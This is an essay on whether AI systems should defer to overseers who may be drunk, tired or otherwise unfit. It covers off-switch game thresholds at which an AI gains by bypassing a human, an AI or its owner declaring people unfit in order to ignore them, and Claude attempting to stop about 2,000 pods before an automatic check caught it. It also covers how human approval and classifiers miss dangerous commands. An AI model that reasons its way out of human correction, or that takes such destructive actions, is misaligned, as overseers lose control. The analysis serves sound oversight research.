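An AI has less reason to let a human switch it off if that human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if a self-driving car were taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is limited reasoning. A very drunk adult's reasoning is also limited for a few hours, so the argument would apply to them.

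If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The formula compares what the robot gains from the human's knowledge with what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. If a person is so drunk that their answers hardly depend on whether the action is good, E[π′] is close to zero and the robot has little or nothing to gain by waiting.

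Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. With their noise parameter set to 1, this person would allow an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1 per cent of the time. Drunk people don't reliably err this way. A drunk driver may manage an empty road and fail when a pedestrian steps out, so the model probably overestimates how reliable a drunk overseer would be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error. It also points out that the game covers any choice about whether to leave a decision to a person, with or without a literal switch.

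### How many mistakes are too many

A simpler version of the game shows how much error the robot should tolerate. Let G be the gain from the action if it is good, multiplied by the probability that it is good. Let L be the loss if it is bad, multiplied by the probability that it is bad. The human errs with probability e, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Acting alone is then worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to the human is worth

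(1 − e)G − eL

Suppose an AI can act alone, switch itself off, or defer to an overseer who misjudges the proposed action with probability e, whether the action is beneficial or harmful. Let G be the action's possible benefit and L its possible harm, each multiplied by its probability, and let switching off have a value of zero. On average, deferring then beats acting alone if e is below L / (G + L), and beats switching off if e is below G / (G + L).

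Suppose an action's expected gain, G, is 8 and its expected loss, L, is 2, so that acting without asking is worth 6. Deferring to the human is worth 8 if they never err, 7 if they err 10 per cent of the time and 6 if they err 20 per cent of the time. Above 20 per cent, the system does better to act without asking. If G is 2 and L is 8 instead, an error rate above 20 per cent means the system should switch itself off. When the overseer is unreliable enough, the system therefore does better to take a promising action, or drop a doubtful one, without asking.

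The kind of mistake an overseer makes also matters. An overseer who is half asleep and approves every action lets the bad ones through but never blocks a good one, so deferring to them is worth G − L, the same as acting alone. Deferring to one who panics and rejects every action is worth zero, because they block the good actions along with the bad. If G is 8 and L is 2, the system loses nothing by deferring to the sleepy overseer but loses 6 by deferring to the panicking one.

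### Why the result is worrying

Many AI safety researchers want machines to stay "corrigible", meaning that people can still stop or change them after something has gone wrong. The 20 per cent threshold is problematic because the system estimates G, L and e itself.

Suppose a system puts L at 0.5 when the true figure is 12, because its designers overlooked a danger. With G still at 8, its threshold falls to about 6 per cent, so it bypasses a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. Acting alone is actually worth −4, while deferring to that human would have been worth 6. The more a system underestimates the harm it could do, the lower the rate of human error at which it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct", and that an underconfident one will be ineffective.

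The problem remains in later versions of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI can always defer if the human is perfectly rational and knows everything, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. Neither case describes a car and its drunk passenger, because the passenger's judgment is impaired but they may still know things the car doesn't, such as that their chest hurts or that a friend's coat is stuck in the door.

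*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an AI that learns to ask its overseer when the risks are high and to act alone when it is safe. This would spare a tired overseer many trivial questions, but the remaining questions would be the ones that most need a clear head.

### Learning from bad orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that treats each order in a series as evidence of what the human wants, then does whatever seems to serve those wants best, even if that means disobeying. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying.

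In the simulations, however, the gain appeared more slowly when humans gave worse orders, because bad orders reveal less about what a person wants. A drunk passenger may give only three or four orders on the way home, so the car would have to rely mainly on what it had learned while that person was sober.

Whether disobedience helps also depends on how accurately the robot models the human. When Milli and colleagues left some of the things the human cared about out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant considerations, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeyed ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one. If the model often couldn't, it was probably missing something, and the robot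 kept obeying.

One of their methods leads the robot to the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. This would suit a car that can't tell how drunk its owner is, but the proof assumes that the human is equally error-prone every time. If the owner is sober on Monday and drunk on Friday, a car that gives both days' orders the same weight could learn the wrong preferences.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". Even so, they think a car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

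### A rule that only narrows

One possible rule is that an overseer's unfitness can narrow what the system is permitted to do but never widen it. If an action needs the owner's approval, a drunk owner's approval doesn't count, and the system has to wait until a fit person approves it.

In the example with G at 8 and L at 2, a system whose overseer errs 30 per cent of the time would gain 6 by acting alone or 5 by deferring, but under the rule it does nothing and gains nothing. The rule's advantage is that a mistaken finding of unfitness can only make the system more cautious, and nobody can give it more freedom by declaring people unfit.

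The rule works best for orders to proceed. A car can refuse a drunk owner's order to raise its speed limit, and a pump can refuse a confused wearer's request for extra insulin. Refusing isn't always safe, though. A passenger having a heart attack may be too ill to judge the road, but a Level 4 car should still obey an order to drive to the hospital, because it doesn't need the passenger's judgement to drive there safely. The rule should therefore apply only to orders whose safety depends on the judgement of the person giving them.

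Orders to stop seem easier to decide about, because stopping limits what the system does. A car should usually obey them even from someone very drunk, who may have smelled smoke or be about to vomit. But if a drunk passenger demands an immediate stop on a motorway, obeying would mean parking in a live lane, so the car should continue to a safe place. This doesn't break the rule if the car would do the same for a sober passenger. Designers can make "stop" mean "end the trip at the next safe place" for everyone.

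It is harder to decide what the car should do if the passenger shouts that the bridge ahead has collapsed. If the car would brake at once for a sober passenger but ignores a drunk one, it is free to keep driving only because the passenger is drunk. If braking hard is a thousandth as harmful as driving off a broken bridge, braking is worthwhile when the passenger has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Even a very drunk passenger may be that reliable.

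The rule fails when the system has no safe way to do nothing. Garmin Autoland takes over the flying because the pilot seems incapacitated, so the pilot's unfitness rightly expands what the machine does. A car that locks the steering wheel when the occupant is drunk also blocks a command that it would accept from a sober one.

A better rule is that a person's unfitness can invalidate their approval but doesn't authorise the system to act on its own. A fit person must already have authorised anything the system then does alone, as the regulator did by certifying the emergency landing system, or the owner did by agreeing to the lock. This would allow Autoland, but not a car that takes its drunk owner to a clinic instead of home without earlier authorisation.

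### Instructions given while sober

An overseer who is still fit can authorise the system to refuse commands they give a few hours later, when they are impaired. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wanted to hear the deadly song of the Sirens, so he stopped his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begged to be released. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* retells the story to explain agreements in which patients consent in advance to treatment or detention that they may later resist. Psychiatry has debated these "Ulysses contracts", or self-binding directives, since the 1970s, mainly for illnesses that come in episodes, such as bipolar disorder.

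A car owner could likewise tell the car on Friday afternoon not to hand over the wheel after midnight, whatever they say then. The Friday instruction is better evidence of what the owner wants, because they gave it with a clear head. It would also have to be binding, because many drunk owners would cancel it if they only had to press a button. Patients can't revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany.

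One objection is that circumstances can change after the owner gives the instruction. On Friday afternoon, the owner didn't know that their child would be in hospital by midnight. Odysseus's crew ran the same risk, since they couldn't have heard him warn them about a rock with wax in their ears. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* explains that English law gives an advance directive the force of a competent adult's present decision if it is "clearly established" and "applicable to the circumstances". An owner could keep the instruction narrow, so that it stops them from driving but lets them choose a new destination, and could name a sober friend who can release the lock.

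Another objection concerns who decides that the condition has been met. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, which draws on a survey of UK patients, calls this the main concern. Clinicians want to step in early in an episode, when it is hardest to be sure that the patient has lost the capacity to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts* adds that the patient they overrule will probably still be legally competent.

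A car's task is easier because the owner can choose a condition the car can measure, such as a breath-alcohol reading or the time of day. A clock is almost never wrong, but a lock based on the time would also lock the wheel on nights when the owner was sober. That is a real loss of freedom, though much smaller than involuntary treatment, and the owner agreed to it.

Few people may bother to give such instructions. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete one and that clinicians rarely base compulsory care on one. Carmakers could get more owners to use the lock by turning it on by default, but if an owner never noticed the setting, the instruction came from the manufacturer rather than the owner.

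### Schlesinger's check on Nixon

The best-known attempt to filter a possibly unfit commander's orders dates from the summer of 1974, when President Nixon faced impeachment over the Watergate scandal. The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025) describes him as under great strain and drinking too much. One congressman recalled Nixon saying that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes, although Nixon was probably trying to convey the burden of his office. According to Kaplan's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger quietly asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, to call him about any "unusual orders" from the president.

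Much of the evidence comes from Schlesinger himself. The Washington Post published the story on 22 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned. Pearls and Irritations, an Australian online journal, reports that the historian Gil Troy suspected Schlesinger of leaking it. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story, arguing that no document or official corroborates it. The messages sent to commanders on 8 and 9 August urged vigilance and promised loyalty to the new president, Gerald Ford, but did not tell anyone to check Nixon's orders.

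At least one official has supported the story, so the claim that none does goes too far. An article by Taylor for Warfare History Network quotes Admiral James Holloway, who headed the Navy at the time. Holloway remembered General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, coming from Schlesinger's office with shaking hands and reading out his notes of the conversation. But Holloway recalled a request that none of the chiefs carry out an order unless all of them agreed, whereas Schlesinger said he had told Brown to bring every White House order straight to him.

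Axios' *First look* (2022) reported that the writer Garrett Graff had found a new witness, an officer who had served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria and remembered seeing a written order from Schlesinger. Graff treats this as proof of the old rumour that Schlesinger took away Nixon's power to launch nuclear weapons. But the officer is anonymous and was paraphrasing from memory almost 50 years later. The order he described forbade deploying troops without the signature of Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and did not mention nuclear weapons.

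Schlesinger probably asked Brown for some kind of check on Nixon's orders. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, accepts that he had a "scheme" to vet the orders and potentially cancel them, and says Ford was furious when Schlesinger told reporters about it. The evidence for a written order from Schlesinger is weak. There is no evidence that Nixon ever gave an order the check would have caught, so the case can't show whether such a check works.

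It is also unclear whether Schlesinger had the authority to impose one. Ordinary military orders already passed through the defence secretary, so asking to see them added little. But Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, concludes that nuclear orders go from the president to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and that the secretary can't block them. His best evidence is a 2015 Air Force doctrine and a former defence secretary's statement. A 1974 directive is more ambiguous.

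Requesting a phone call before carrying out an unusual order to attack fits the narrowing rule, because it gives no commander a new power to launch. The call causes delay, which could matter a great deal during a real attack. Checking every order would be worse, because it would also delay orders to call off an attack.

Schlesinger's power to cancel orders would have been more troubling. It would have narrowed what the armed forces could do, but it would also have transferred some of the president's authority to a man nobody had elected. The same can happen with an AI system, since whoever approves orders in an unfit overseer's place gains power. The Twenty-fifth Amendment already provided an open procedure, in which the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. The president can contest that declaration and have Congress decide, but could not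 have appealed Schlesinger's check in this way.

The following year, after Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, Ford ordered the bombing of Cambodian targets. He concluded that Schlesinger had deliberately defied those orders, and didn't believe Schlesinger's denial. The dispute shows why even a fit president would object to a subordinate with a private veto, though it doesn't prove that Schlesinger had got used to filtering orders.

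### Declaring people unfit in order to ignore them

Anyone who would rather not obey an overseer benefits from finding them unfit. In the example with G at 8 and L at 2, the system only has to estimate the human's error rate at above 20 per cent to justify acting alone. The system's owner may have a similar motive. A taxi company whose cars dismissed late-night requests to stop as drunken nonsense would complete more paid trips. The company could do this without lying about anyone, by setting a very low threshold for "drunk".

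In late 1973, while training to launch nuclear missiles, US Air Force Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Kaplan, the Air Force immediately took him off the course, gave him a desk job and, after a review board hearing, forced him out. Wellerstein sees the case as illustrating what "reliability" means for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Air Force had a reason to worry about a launch officer who might hesitate, but by declaring Hering unreliable it also avoided answering his question.

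Wellerstein points out that the Defense Department continuously evaluates the people who handle nuclear weapons but, as far as he can tell, doesn't evaluate the president this way. He doubts that it has a formal way to judge a president's competence, and notes that mentally impaired people can be remarkably lucid. He worries less about an obviously deranged order than a rash one, because he trusts that officers would somehow avoid carrying out the deranged one.

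Leaving doubts about a commander's fitness unresolved is also dangerous, because each officer then has to decide alone which orders count. Kaplan describes a Senate hearing on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. General Robert Kehler, who testified, was privately troubled that senators might question the president's fitness and then do nothing, which would leave the generals with a chain of command that no one could trust.

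If a car finds its owner unfit, the finding should be specific, because a vague one such as "owner unreliable" could justify ignoring any order. With a finding such as "no manual driving until a breath test is below the limit", the owner knows which orders the car will refuse, why, and how to end the restriction. The car should also let the owner challenge the finding with a different kind of test, and keep a record of the orders it refused so that someone with no stake in the matter can review them.

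The narrowing rule removes much of the incentive to make false findings of impairment, because the system gains no new powers from them. The rule doesn't help when the company wants to refuse the command. A carmaker could reject a drunk owner's request to cancel a subscription or switch off data collection, on the grounds that the owner wasn't fit to decide. The company should honour such requests however drunk the owner is, because the owner can easily reverse them the next morning.

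## Fitness rules for people who supervise AI at work

An employer can do more than a car can to ensure an overseer is fit, because the employer chooses who works, when and for how long. Workers supervise AI by checking automated decisions on loans or job applications, watching screens in control rooms, or approving the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code). Industries in which a drunk or tired worker can kill people have had fitness rules for decades, and employers who use AI could borrow from those rules.

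### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has unusually complete rules. Part 26 of its regulations covers alcohol, drugs, fatigue and other causes of impairment.

Under the NRC's *§ 26.103 Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol*, a worker fails an alcohol test at a BAC of 0.04, at 0.03 after an hour at work, or at 0.02 after two hours. The falling limit makes sense because the body clears at least 0.01 an hour, so someone at 0.02 after two hours was probably at 0.04 or more on arrival. Workers must also not drink for five hours before a scheduled shift. Five hours may clear only 0.05, so a heavy drinker could obey that rule and still fail the test.

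A plant may need to call in someone who has been drinking to deal with an emergency. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows a possibly impaired person to work under set controls if necessary. It also bars the plant from punishing them for drinking, which gives them a reason to admit it. According to the text on FindLaw, a worker who shows signs of another impairment, such as illness, may return to duty only after the problem is resolved and an assessment shows they are fit.

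Reactor operators and other key staff may work at most 16 hours in any 24 hours and 72 hours in any seven days. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* generally counts breaks within a shift as work. Plants must also either give these staff a minimum number of days off or keep their average to at most 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks, an alternative described in the NRC's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs*.

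Random drug and alcohol tests back up these rules, but they are a poor check on whether someone is fit on a given day. At the current rate, a plant carries out about one random test a year for every two workers. Someone who comes to work drunk on one day of a 250-day working year has about a 1 in 500 chance of being tested that day. The tests mainly deter drug and alcohol use and catch people who use repeatedly.

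Drug tests can be slow. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a reactor operator in Tennessee who gave a random sample on 17 July 2025 and performed reactor duties two days later. On 28 July, the laboratory reported cocaine in the sample. In 2025, 1,174 nuclear workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the most in five years, and a record 293 were caught trying to cheat. These figures don't show how many were impaired on duty, because a urine test can detect a drug days after its effects have worn off.

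In June 2026 the NRC proposed halving random testing for plant employees outside the most safety-critical jobs, a cut of about 12,600 tests a year. It cited 35 years of low positive rates in this group. New York State objected that the NRC had not analysed the effects. The rates could be low because these workers rarely use drugs or because the tests deter them, and the NRC's figure is consistent with both. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to have its rewritten rules ready by 23 November.

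A separate proposal for very small reactors would let a plant design its own fitness programme, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The plant would have to show either that the reactor needs no operator action to keep radiation below a set dose after an accident, or that no credible human error could cause a higher dose. The operator's condition matters less in such a plant because the reactor depends less on the operator, as with a Level 4 car.

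### Pilots, controllers and drivers

| Job in the United States | Alcohol | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Below 0.04, and none for 8 hours before duty | 9 to 14 hours on duty with a two-pilot crew, depending on start time and number of flights |
| Air traffic controller | Below 0.04, and none for 8 hours before duty | 10 hours in a row |
| Truck driver | Below 0.04, and none for 4 hours before duty | 11 hours' driving, none of it after the 14th hour on duty |

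Truck drivers must also take 10 hours off before a shift, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 395.3*. Bus drivers need only 8 hours off before driving for up to 10 hours, according to eCFR's *§ 395.5 Maximum driving time for passenger-carrying vehicles*. The staff who oversee the safety of experimental rocket flights do work closer to supervising AI than driving is. CustomsMobile's *§ 437.51* limits them to 12 consecutive hours of work and 60 hours in the week before a flight, and requires at least 8 hours of rest after a 12-hour shift.

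The exact limits on working hours are partly guesswork. In 2011 the FMCSA, which regulates trucking, wanted to cut the daily driving limit from 11 hours to 10 but couldn't show that the lower limit would have greater net benefits. Hours limits also guarantee only the opportunity to sleep, so a pilot who spends a 10-hour rest period awake with a sick child can still report for duty within the rules.

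A US railway employee who tests at an alcohol level of 0.02 or more but below 0.04 must stay off duty until their next scheduled shift, and for at least eight hours. According to eCFR, the reading does not violate the federal alcohol rule, and a train driver can't lose their certificate for it under that rule. An employer could likewise send home someone who is too tired to review an AI's work, without accusing them of misconduct.

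Short alertness tests could catch people whom an hours limit misses. The best known is the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button whenever a signal appears on a screen. The standard version takes ten minutes and counts responses slower than half a second as lapses, and there is also a three-minute version. The employer would need to compare each person with their own rested results, since some rested people are slower than others. Even then, pressing a button quickly doesn't show that someone can judge a loan application. US airlines instead require pilots to declare themselves fit before each flight. That declaration is weak evidence, since Sundelin and colleagues found that even rested people are poor judges of their own performance.

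### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to rank job applicants or assess credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

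Neither article mentions fatigue, alcohol or illness. The only human weakness Article 14 names is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Telling overseers about automation bias may therefore do little to reduce it.

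A lawyer could argue that a drunk or exhausted person can't oversee a system "effectively", or that "necessary support" includes rest breaks. That reading seems fair, but it gives employers no numerical limit to follow. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also leaves other legal duties in place, including EU working-time law, which generally entitles employees to 11 hours' rest a day and caps the average week at 48 hours. Those limits protect workers in general and don't depend on how hard a particular system is to supervise.

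The oversight rules do not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. Later standards could still cover fitness. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

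### Approving what an AI agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93 per cent.

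A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are reviewing badly. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. The testers thought they were in a coding study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. A classifier, a separate AI check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

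The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's data is at risk. Anthropic also wanted to show that its automatic check could replace the prompts. But real users could do several times better than 13.6 per cent and still miss most dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automatic check over manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

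Many users give up overseeing the agent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then gets the doubtful cases, as a Level 3 driver gets the difficult stretches of road, although the blocked actions at least warn the user to look carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because approving those out of habit could do the most damage.

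### Fatigue, habit and justified trust

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness could explain some of the fall, but unless most of the testers arrived exhausted, it can't explain why they missed about 83 per cent near the start.

Habit is another explanation. A person who has clicked "approve" dozens of times may do it again before reading the prompt. The testers also had some reason to trust the agent more as the session went on. Someone who starts with no idea how often the agent proposes dangerous commands, and then sees 50 safe ones, might estimate a 1 in 52 chance that the next is dangerous (a standard formula gives 1/(n + 2) after n safe commands). This makes it reasonable to read less closely, but a few seconds' reading is still worthwhile when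 there is a 2 per cent chance of losing a database.

An experiment could test whether fatigue, habit or trust made the testers less accurate. After 50 prompts, researchers could give one group a half-hour rest, show another a differently designed prompt, and tell a third that the agent had recently tried to delete somebody's files. The biggest recovery in accuracy would point to fatigue if it followed the rest, to habit if it followed the new design, and to trust if it followed the warning. Anthropic reports no such comparison and no measure of how tired its testers were.

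Users can be much more critical when asked a different question. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans, but it suggests that they read them. "Approval fatigue" may therefore be mostly inattention, in which case asking fewer and better questions will help more than sleep. A reviewer on a night shift can be both inattentive and tired, and then needs sleep as well as fewer and better questions.

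### Limiting the load

To cap a reviewer's workload, an employer has to know how long a proper check takes. It can time rested reviewers on cases where it knows the right answer. If an accurate check takes two minutes and a shift includes five hours of reviewing, one person can handle 150 cases. If 600 arrive, that person has 30 seconds for each, and the employer needs to add three reviewers, take fewer cases or let the queue grow.

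The cap works only if the extra cases wait. If the system approves them automatically when the reviewer reaches the limit, they still go unchecked. The employer should also record each time a manager overrides the cap. Nuclear plants must report how many workers received one waiver of the limits on work hours, how many received two, and so on, according to CustomsMobile. A similar record for AI reviewers would show whether a few people were regularly doing the extra work.

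Software can reduce a reviewer's load by clearing routine cases. Dangerous cases then make up a larger share of what remains, which should make them easier to notice, since people often miss rare hazards. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic check for all his own coding but reviews each item himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who look for patterns over days or weeks, such as a gradual drop in a medical system's accuracy. Looking for patterns doesn't have to happen in real time, so it can wait until somebody is rested.

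### Seeded test cases

Employers can measure a reviewer's accuracy by mixing cases with known faults into the reviewer's work. Airport X-ray machines do this by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag. Nuclear plants check their drug-testing laboratories the same way, by sending them samples whose contents they already know.

The faulty cases have to look like ordinary ones and arrive at unpredictable times. The system must prevent the approval of a faulty case from having any real effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, and should notify the reviewer afterwards so they can learn from a miss.

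How many are needed depends on how large a fall in accuracy the employer wants to notice. Suppose a rested reviewer catches 90 per cent of seeded faults, and the employer wants to know if that falls to 70 per cent. With five seeded cases, the test is nearly useless, because a reviewer at 70 per cent would still catch at least four of them about half the time. With 25 cases, the employer could investigate whenever the reviewer misses six or more. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of misses, then yields:

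| True accuracy | Average misses in 25 | Chance of six or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 7.5 | 81% |

To notice a fall to 80 per cent with similar reliability would take about three times as many cases.

If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day and 1 in 20 is seeded, they need five days to get through 25 seeded cases. The employer can therefore use the test to find out that someone has been working badly all week, but not whether they are fit tonight. The employer could check a whole shift more quickly by pooling results. Ten reviewers would together see 50 seeded cases in one night, enough to show a large drop in the group's accuracy but not who caused it.

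A flagged reviewer should be rested and tested again before any harsher measure is taken. Even a reviewer whose accuracy never drops has a 3 per cent chance of being flagged each week, and so can expect one or two flags a year. The test may also overstate reviewers' accuracy, because seeding makes faults more common, which keeps people alert, and tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

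### Waiting for a rested person

When a reviewer is too tired, an employer can often postpone the decision, but it first has to sort the agent's actions by whether they can be undone. The agent can save a draft at any hour, but before deleting the only copy of a database, it should wait for approval from a named person who is on duty and rested. If no such person answers, the action should stay on hold, because an unfit overseer's approval does not count.

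Anthropic gives an example of an action worth holding. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automatic check caught this, but a tired engineer might have approved the same request.

The employer can estimate how much it is worth to wait for a rested reviewer. Suppose 1 in 200 proposed deletions is a mistake that would cost $50,000, and that a tired reviewer misses 60 per cent of these mistakes while a rested one misses 20 per cent. Waiting then prevents an average loss of $100 per deletion (0.4 × 1/200 × $50,000), so a deletion should wait until morning if the delay costs less than that. A security fix during an attack can't wait until morning, so the employer needs a rested person on call or an action approved in advance, such as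 disconnecting the affected machine.

No employer sets the hours of someone working alone at midnight on a personal project. The company that makes the AI agent could offer a setting that holds irreversible actions until morning, and the user could turn it on while still alert.

### Why a second reviewer may not help

Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults would together miss only 1 per cent, if their mistakes were unrelated. The AI Act relies on this idea for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.)

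The two reviewers are more likely to miss the same faults if both are tired at the same hour. Suppose a system produces 800 faults by day and 200 at night, and a reviewer misses 10 per cent by day and 50 per cent at night. One reviewer would miss 180 of the 1,000, or 18 per cent. An employer who squared that rate to estimate how many faults both reviewers would miss would expect about 32. They would actually miss 8 by day and 50 at night, or 58 in all, because both are tired at night. If the second reviewer checked the night's cases the next morning, when rested, the pair would miss only 10 of those, and 18 overall.

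Even this assumes that the two reviewers have only tiredness in common. Two rested people with the same training may overlook the same fault, and a second reviewer who can see that the first approved a case may not check it carefully. The word "separately" in the AI Act addresses only the second problem.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a human and a machine can also miss the same dangers. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, or 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the ones the classifier blocked. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

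*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) treats the same problem mathematically. It studies debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to check directly, and the person judges smaller questions that come up in the argument. Repeating a question and averaging the answers helps if people's mistakes are random, but not if they are systematic, meaning that people give the same wrong answer every time. In that case, the method needs different questions.

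Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In their protocol, one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues against it. Bob may replace the human's answers to up to that fraction of questions with any other answers. In theory, if both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still work whichever of the human's answers were wrong, up to that fraction.

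The main difficulty is that ε, the share of questions a judge gets wrong, depends on which questions are asked and when. People may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but the debaters could steer the argument towards exactly those questions. Similarly, a person who is right 99 per cent of the time overall may be wrong far more often when tired at four in the morning, and a debate held at that hour would depend entirely on the answers they give then. Asking the same person again five minutes later would not help much, but asking them after a night's sleep might.

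Irving returns to the problem with Bowkis, Buhl and others in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that if AI agents take over the research meant to keep AI safe, the agents' work will contain systematic errors that people fail to detect, because human judgement is flawed on many of the questions involved. They add that existing methods, including debate, may not solve this because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together.

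These arguments are theoretical, and measuring ε is hard when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion below Hilton and Irving's post is to give teams of experts more time on some of the questions and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. An employer could do the same on a small scale by having rested reviewers recheck a random sample of the night shift's decisions. The reviewers might also find kinds of fault that nobody had thought to seed.
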